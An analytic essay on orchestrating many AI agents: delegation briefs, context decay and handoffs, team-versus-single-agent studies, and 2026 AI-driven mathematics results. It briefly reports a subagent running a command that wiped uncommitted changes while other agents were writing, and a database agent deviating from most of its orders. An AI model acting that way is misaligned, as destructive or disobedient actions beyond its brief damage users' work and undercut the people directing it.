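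Cognition had less success with a small, fast model that could call on a stronger one for advice. The small model often called at the wrong times or with the wrong questions. Sending its entire context with a broad question such as "what should I do?" worked better than sending a narrow question, because the stronger model could then point out what the small one had missed. Pairing two strong models brought clearer gains, because each could handle the work it did best.

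For week-long jobs with many separate changes, Cognition uses a manager that divides the work among other Devins, each on its own virtual machine. It also tried letting Devins message one another freely. In *The Age of Async Agents*, Latent Space's interview with Yan, free messaging comes across as chaotic, and a manager with fairly isolated subagents remains the practical arrangement.

### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

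Tran and Kiela (2026) have since compared a single agent with five kinds of team in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They used questions that require a model to connect several facts, and gave the single agent and each team the same total number of reasoning tokens. The teams included one that split the question into subtasks, one that held a debate and one that picked the best of several independent answers.

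With a budget of 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, debate 38.0% and parallel subtasks 34.2%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best.

Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason. Let C be everything the single agent can see, M the messages that agents in a team pass on, and Y the right answer. Because M depends only on C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does:

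I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal reader of C therefore makes no more errors than an ideal reader of M.

The inequality is correct but has little bearing on long jobs. It assumes a reader that uses its context perfectly, and Tran and Kiela themselves predict that teams can catch up as the single agent's use of its context gets worse. It also ignores the effort of working something out. The axioms of number theory contain all the information in a proof of the 67.2% bound, yet a report stating the proof saves an orchestrator a lot of thinking. And once the work outgrows the window, the single agent no longer has C either, only a summary it wrote before it knew what it would need.

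Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team of three on customer service tasks, which involve talking to a simulated customer and changing records under a written policy. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, another agent advised on policy, and only the database agent could use the tools. All three ran on the same model as the single agent and shared a limit on written tokens, based on how many the single agent had used. The limit excluded input because the single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, so including it would mostly have counted the team's duplicated prompts.

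Over about 7,950 conversations, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 44. With no limit on its tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, and did so using 5.5 times as many tokens. It did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, although such a reduction was the main reason to expect a benefit. It often ran out of tokens or failed to act.

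Some of the gap comes from how Yang and Shi built the team. The orchestrator never saw the tools' specifications, and the database agent deviated from about three quarters of its orders to change records. Yang and Shi had a fix ready but didn't run it in the main experiment. They also used small models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The study is good evidence against this team on short jobs with one customer, but weak evidence about frontier models on jobs that last days.

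Yang and Shi tested a rule of thumb from Kim and colleagues (2026), who compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Teams tended to help when the single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time and to hurt when it succeeded more often. This makes sense if coordination adds a fairly constant overhead, because a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement. But the statistical effect behind the threshold was no longer significant under a stricter correction, and in Yang and Shi's setting the team scored 13 and 22 points lower even in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain.

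Nearly all of these tasks fit comfortably in one context window, so delegation added overhead for the teams and brought little benefit. Subagents helped more with Xia and colleagues' search agents, whose runs were longer and cluttered with dead ends. But subagents were the best remedy only for the stronger model, so a model also has to be good at delegating.

### How delegation goes wrong

The simplest failure is a vague brief. *子智能体委派*, Nous Research's documentation for an agent harness, gives "Fix the error" as a bad example because the subagent has no information about which error the orchestrator means. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend that every brief state the objective, output format, tools and boundaries. Their example asks a subagent to find out why a PDF of a schedule is out of date and to return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. The subagent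 must not edit anything, and must stop after 12 minutes or as soon as it has one cause that a test could disprove.

A precise brief can still omit information that the orchestrator has and the subagents need. Garg loaded coding and design guidelines into the orchestrator and assumed that the subagents would follow them too. They didn't, because the harness passes on such guidelines only if the orchestrator includes them in the brief.

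Subagents that make changes at the same time can also make conflicting decisions. One might store times in UTC while another reads them as local time, and each one's code would pass its own tests. In Garg's session, a subagent ran a command that temporarily removes all uncommitted changes from the project while other subagents were still writing files. By luck, nothing broke. Giving each subagent its own copy of the project, as Cognition does, prevents such accidents, though someone still has to reconcile the copies. Misalignment between agents caused 36% of the failures in a study of more than 1,600 recorded runs by Cemri and colleagues, according to O'Reilly's *Why Multi-Agent Systems Need Memory Engineering*.

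Finally, the orchestrator sees a conclusion without the work behind it, so a wrong report looks much like a right one. If each report is right 95% of the time and a result depends on 60 of them, the chance that all are right is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If checks catch and correct nine errors in ten, that chance rises to 74%. The 74% figure assumes the checker's mistakes are independent of the author's, but two instances of the same model may well share a blind spot. The zeta run's numerical tests and Lean proof were valuable because they didn't depend on another instance's opinion.

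### When the orchestrator becomes the limit

Reports eventually fill the orchestrator's window as well. Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes coordinates more than a thousand subagents, and a thousand reports of 2,000 tokens come to two million tokens, twice its window. To avoid this, an orchestrator can use some agents as managers, each of which summarizes the reports of a group of subagents. With 25 managers of 40 subagents each, every manager reads 80,000 tokens of reports and the orchestrator reads only 50,000. However, each finding is then summarized twice, and the orchestrator never sees details that a manager leaves out as minor.

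Careless checks on subagents can fill the window much sooner. When Garg's orchestrator checked on its running subagents, the tool twice returned a complete transcript of tens of thousands of tokens. A 40,000-token transcript takes up as much room as 20 reports, and it stays in the orchestrator's context for every later turn.

The orchestrator's time is also limited. If it needs two minutes to read a report and write the next brief, and each subagent works for 30 minutes, it can keep about 15 of them busy. Any more would mostly sit idle. Subagents that work for hours, as in the zeta run, greatly reduce this problem, but they also work longer without correction. Cognition still considers it an open problem how a subagent should share a discovery that changes what the others should be doing.

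More time and space wouldn't help with a fault that shows up only when someone combines details from different parts. Suppose one subagent studies the website's database and finds that a request holds a connection for 9 seconds, while another studies the payment service and finds that the payment company takes 8.5 seconds to answer. Together these figures suggest that the site keeps a database connection open while it waits for the payment. Either figure may look routine on its own, and if a subagent leaves its figure out, the orchestrator can't link the two. A searchable log of the subagents' histories lets the orchestrator look up a missing figure, but only once it suspects that the figure matters.

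## Do these limits favour many short-lived instances?

An orchestrator gives each subagent an empty window partly because models work worse in a crowded one. The same reasoning seems to settle how developers should spend computing power in general:

1. An instance becomes less productive as its context fills.
2. A fresh instance doesn't carry that penalty.
3. Passing the work to a fresh instance costs less than the penalty.
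4. So developers should spend computing power on many short-lived instances instead of a few that think for longer.

The conclusion runs two decisions together. A developer has to decide how much an instance writes before the harness empties its window, and also how many lines of work to run at once. Suppose the budget is 100 million tokens and each instance writes 50 tokens a second. Counting only the text that the instances write, the options are:

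| | One line of work | 100 lines of work |
|---|---|---|
| Windows of a million tokens | 100 windows in a row, 23 days | 1 window each, under 6 hours |
| Windows of 155,000 tokens | about 645 windows in a row, 23 days | 6 or 7 windows each, under 6 hours |

If full windows slow an agent down and handoffs add little overhead, the developer should choose shorter windows. But this is no reason to run a hundred lines instead of one, because a single line can use 645 short windows in a row. The number of lines depends on other things, such as whether the job splits into independent parts and whether 23 days is too long to wait.

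### The best length for a window

A simple model shows how decay and handoffs trade off. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that after t tokens of work, an instance's next token is worth e^(−t/T) as much as a fresh instance's. Each window also spends h tokens on the handoff, writing notes and reading them back, which brings the solution no closer. The average productivity over a window of W tokens is then

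(T/W) × (1 − e^(−(W−h)/T))

With T = 500,000, a token written after 500,000 tokens of work is worth 37% of one written at the start. The table shows the average for this T and for a model that decays ten times more slowly (T = 5,000,000), with h = 20,000 in both cases.

| Window | T = 500,000 | T = 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 58% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 79% |
| 155,000 | 76% | 86% |
| 300,000 | 71% | 91% |
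| 460,000 | 64% | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 43% | 89% |

The best window is about 155,000 tokens for the faster decay and about 460,000 for the slower one. Shorter windows waste too much on handoffs, and longer ones lose too much to decay. The best amount of work per window is close to √(2hT), so making T ten times larger only roughly triples it. Window length also matters much less for the better model, which loses three points by filling the whole million tokens.

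Nobody has measured T for whole jobs, and the studies of context rot are consistent with a very wide range of values. Gemini 3 Flash's success on LOCA-bench fell to a third in runs of about 100,000 tokens. If context length caused the whole drop, T would be around 90,000 tokens and the best window about 74,000. Bigger tasks caused some of the drop, so T is probably higher. GPT-6 Astra's retrieval score drops by less than four points as its window fills, which would put T near ten million tokens and the best window near 650,000. That estimate is based only on retrieval, so it is probably too high for debugging.

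The exponential also leaves out the start of a job, when an instance improves as it reads. An agent that has just opened a large program can't do much until it has read some of the code. If every fresh window repeats 30,000 tokens of that reading, h is really 50,000.

A fresh instance starts with an empty window, but it can still inherit a false belief, like Gemini's about the Tea, from the summary it reads. Cognition's code reviewer works well from a fresh start because it gets no summary, but an instance that has to continue the writer's work needs one.

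### What each handoff loses

The model so far assumes perfect notes. Suppose instead that each handoff loses findings that the next window spends more tokens rediscovering. Those tokens act like a larger h:

| Rediscovery per handoff | Best window, T = 500,000 | Average productivity | Best window, T = 5 million | Average productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155,000 | 76% | 460,000 | 92% |
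| 50,000 tokens | 310,000 | 61% | 880,000 | 85% |
| 100,000 tokens | 430,000 | 54% | the full million | 81% |
| 200,000 tokens | 630,000 | 44% | the full million | 72% |

If rediscovery takes 100,000 tokens, an agent that kept to windows of 155,000 would average only 22% productivity. The case for short windows therefore depends as much on the quality of the notes as on context rot.

Some losses are worse because the agent never finds out that anything is missing. Suppose each handoff has a 5% chance of losing something the job can't succeed without. A job of two million tokens takes 13 windows of 155,000 tokens, and the chance that all 12 handoffs keep everything essential is 54%. Two full windows need only one handoff, so their chance is 95%. Multiplying these chances by productivities of 76% for the short windows and 43% for the full ones gives about 41% for both plans. In a job of ten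 million tokens, the short windows need 64 handoffs and have a 4% chance of losing nothing essential, compared with 63% for the full windows. The full windows are then much the better choice, despite their decay.

So handoffs can cost more or less than the penalty they avoid, depending mostly on how much of the progress sits in files.

### Relay programming

*Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment that the research organisation Ought ran with people from September to November 2018. Each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had never seen the problem. The players solved some problems this way, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

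One player recalled opening a ten-page document of attempts with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the entire ten minutes. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task. On one problem about prime numbers, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which takes ten minutes and doesn't require understanding the rest. Finding a bug was harder to hand over, because the player often had to understand both the problem and the code.

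The length of the notes limits how long the relay can make progress. If they grow by a quarter of a page per turn and a page takes a minute to read, then after 40 turns reading them leaves players no time for anything else. Some teams noticed this and spent whole turns tidying the notes. One reader proposed assigning a player to do only that every few turns.

Ought tested whether people can solve hard problems by breaking them into pieces that make sense on their own, an idea called factored cognition. The results were poor, but the organisers drew no firm conclusion because the cause could have been the choice of problems, the teams or the software. They also mention a study in which people passed on tips for using a tool. Receiving a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because it discouraged experiments. A summary that presents a guess as settled can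 likewise discourage an agent from testing it.

Models are far better suited to a relay than people are. A person reading 250 words a minute would need an hour to read 20,000 tokens of notes, which is about 15,000 words. A model reads them in seconds, and they take up about an eighth of a 155,000-token window. Blockchain News reports that Claude used such a relay to write a program that simulates photons, neutrinos and other matter in the early universe. Claude carried a single line of work through several sessions with short windows, keeping a file of finished tasks, failed approaches and the reasons they failed. The program's results came within one percent of those from the standard reference program.

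### What "short-lived" means

Suppose the harness shuts an instance down instead of compacting its window, then starts a new one with the same summary and the same recent turns. The work continues exactly as it would have, because the weights and the context are identical. It is therefore only a matter of wording whether we call an agent in its tenth window one long-lived instance or the tenth in a series of short-lived ones.

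If the harness starts two instances from one summary to continue the same work, they soon diverge because models choose tokens partly at random, but both inherit any errors in the summary. If the summary has a 10% chance of containing a false claim that ruins the work, both instances fail for that reason 10% of the time. Two agents with separately written summaries, each with an independent 10% risk, would both fail this way only 1% of the time.

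A new model can also read an older model's notes, so the work can continue when the weights change, although the notes may be less useful to the new model. GPT-6 Astra's private shorthand in the ARC-AGI-3 games suited Astra, but a different model might misread it.

A line of work can therefore outlast the context windows and instances that carry it out, and even the model that began it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run in August 2026 in which Claude spent about eleven days translating the theorem's proof into Lean. The developer can make the windows in such a run as short as they like, as long as the work carries over from one window to the next.

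### When more lines help

Running several attempts helps if they are independent and somebody can tell which one succeeded. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time with 100,000 tokens and 35% of the time with 200,000, and extra tokens add nothing after that. With a budget of 400,000 tokens, one long attempt succeeds 35% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 58% with two attempts of 200,000 tokens (1 − 0.65²) and 59% with four attempts of 100,000 (1 − 0.8⁴). Once an attempt stops being productive, the developer should use the rest of the budget for new ones.

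If the solution instead takes 300,000 tokens of steps that each build on the last, separate attempts of 100,000 tokens would never succeed, however many were run. Even when one attempt is long enough, the attempts may tend to miss the same things, in which case the fourth adds much less than the second.

Mathematics is the best place to see what many parallel lines of work can do, because a proof checker can pick out the one correct attempt from thousands of wrong ones. Mathematics is also unusually easy to delegate.

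### 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and speeds up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite.

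OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It had a new internal model, still in training and much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and it assigned groups of agents to every open prize problem and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to prove that they do not.

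The breakthrough came from an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that solutions to these equations can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, put the Euler solution in their prompts, and switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

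OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and included them in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts and was running about 10,000 agents at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

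The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or 13 million each if the 10,000 wrote all of it. That would fill GPT-6 Astra's context window about 12 times. Over 88 hours, it is 41 tokens a second, so an average agent would have been writing almost without a break. The real average is probably lower, because other groups wrote some of the tokens and new agents may have replaced finished ones. Still, the average would fit in one window of Astra's size only if the run had used about 124,000 instances. The run combined a very large number of lines of work with long individual lines, so it doesn't show the value of short-lived instances.

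The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each on the same assumption. On average, an agent therefore wrote about 48,000 tokens between messages and sent one roughly every 20 minutes. Even if the messages averaged only 100 tokens, reading them all would have filled Astra's window more than 250 times. No agent could have followed the whole effort, so a digest of each group's best ideas was useful.

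Parts of the run also had to happen in order. Nobody could put the Euler solution into a prompt until agents had found it, and finding it took more than half as long as the whole project. More agents might have found it sooner, or they might mostly have repeated one another's attempts. OpenAI reports no run with fewer agents for comparison. A run of this scale needed instances working in parallel, because one instance writing 50 tokens a second would need 82 years to produce 130 billion tokens.

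According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents' proof also relied heavily on existing work, a strategy that Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had developed over several years. The strategy combines infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, and by 2023 the two had made it work for a version of the Euler equations. The force in their solution was not smooth, so the agents had to make it smooth to meet the prize problem's requirements.

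Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked from the same strategy for almost a year with the help of Claude and Codex. Willison recounts that progress was slow until a breakthrough on 15 August, and that a week later they had a verified proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Their work had started the rumours. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had improved its models. Even the rumour may have helped OpenAI, which learned from it that these problems were within reach of current models.

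Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across the prize problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Navier–Stokes accounts for $6.5 million of that.

### Other mathematical results of 2026

A Claude model solved a similarly famous problem with about 1/9,000 as much text. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes or no for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, and the exponential time hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm that an internal research model found on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no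 human input.

That is about what an average agent wrote in the Navier–Stokes run. One instance could write it in a little over three days at 50 tokens a second, though Anthropic doesn't say how many instances it used or how many attempts at this or other problems failed. If the company tried a thousand problems with the same budget, it used closer to 14 billion tokens to get this result.

Alpöge guided the AI-assisted search that led to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he announced on 20 November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, and two of the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library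 endorsed it the next day. The public accounts do not give the number of agents or tokens.

The written-out proof is some 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). At 700 tokens a page, that is 42 million tokens, or 40 times Astra's context window. No current model with a window of that size could hold the whole proof at once, and none had to, because Lean checked each part. Alpöge thinks most of the length is unnecessary, which suggests that adding new pieces was easier for Claude than simplifying existing ones.

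OpenAI's release of 6 October is the clearest example of many separate lines of work. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That is a success rate of about 9%, counting partial progress. Parallel work clearly suits a collection like this, because nothing learned on one problem is needed for the next.

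| Result | Published scale | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Euler equations without force, September | nearly 100 agents, 50 hours | choosing the problem |
| Navier–Stokes, September | about 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 130 billion output tokens | moving agents and ideas between groups |
| 722 manuscripts, October | about 4,000 problems | mostly one prompt per problem |
| 3-SAT, October | 14 million output tokens | none for the core algorithm |
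| Riemann hypothesis, November | not published | a mathematician steered the search |

The amount of text varies so much between successes that the number of copies can't be the deciding factor. The models and problems also differed, and companies publish their successes much more often than their failures. Willison complained about this in August, when OpenAI reported solving ten long-standing problems for under $2,000 each but didn't say how many others it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve.

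How the instances work together also matters. An Anthropic run in the summer found an attack on a proposed digital-signature scheme in about 60 hours for $100,000. According to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, the key idea came from two agents working together. In the Riemann zeta run, by contrast, one Claude subagent found the one-half bound alone in three and a half hours.

These results show that limited windows prevent less than was commonly thought. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), listed long context, long-term planning and consistency among the likely obstacles to AI doing good mathematics research on its own. Sixteen months later, models had done research that took far more text than one window holds. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk,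 as saying that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

### Copies and speed in forecasts

Forecasts of how fast AI could speed up AI research often start from how many copies a company can run and how fast each one thinks. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes a fictional company that runs 200,000 copies of a model in March 2027. It equates them with 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Multiplying those two figures gives the labour of 1.5 million such programmers at normal speed.

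Economists don't treat extra researchers that way. In a standard growth model, which goes back to Charles Jones's work in the 1990s, N researchers contribute N^λ, with λ between 0 and 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* makes a similar point about groups, whose output often fails to grow in proportion to their size. Speed has no such penalty, because a faster researcher finishes each step before starting the next. If copies think s times as fast as people, progress per year is proportional to

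s × N^λ

With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many copies gives ten times the progress, while making one copy a hundred times as fast gives a hundred times the progress. The workforce in *AI 2027* would then contribute about 6,700 times as much as one programmer working alone (30 × √50,000), instead of 1.5 million times as much. The value of λ for copies of one model is unknown. Copies may duplicate more work than people do, because they tend to have the same ideas. But they can share findings faster, and OpenAI tried to reduce duplication by giving its groups different versions of the problem.

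In the scenario, all this labour speeds up algorithmic progress only about fourfold, because of diminishing returns and bottlenecks such as the computing power needed for experiments. The 1.5 million figure is therefore not a measure of progress.

In this formula, limited windows reduce each agent's speed. An agent that loses 24% of its productivity to decay and handoffs moves its line of work forward at 76% of full speed, however many other agents there are. With λ = 0.5, a company would need about 1.7 times as many copies to make up for that loss. Raising an agent's average productivity from 43% with full windows to 76% with the best ones, as in the illustrative model, would be worth as much as tripling the number of copies. On these assumptions, a company would do better to improve handoffs than to add instances.

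A forecast also needs to account for how long a copy can stay on track when each step of its work depends on earlier ones. Copies that lose track after a day can't finish a project that takes a month of such steps, no matter how many copies there are or how fast they run, unless someone finds a way to divide it. METR's figure of about a working week applies to tasks with checkable answers, and forecasters who treat a copy as a full researcher assume it can do much more than that.

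Work that depends on experiments favours running several agents in parallel. A two-day training run still takes two days for an agent that thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so faster thinking shortens only the planning and the reading of results. With enough chips for ten such runs at once, ten agents could test ten ideas in two days, while one fast agent that waited for each result before starting the next run would need about 20 days.
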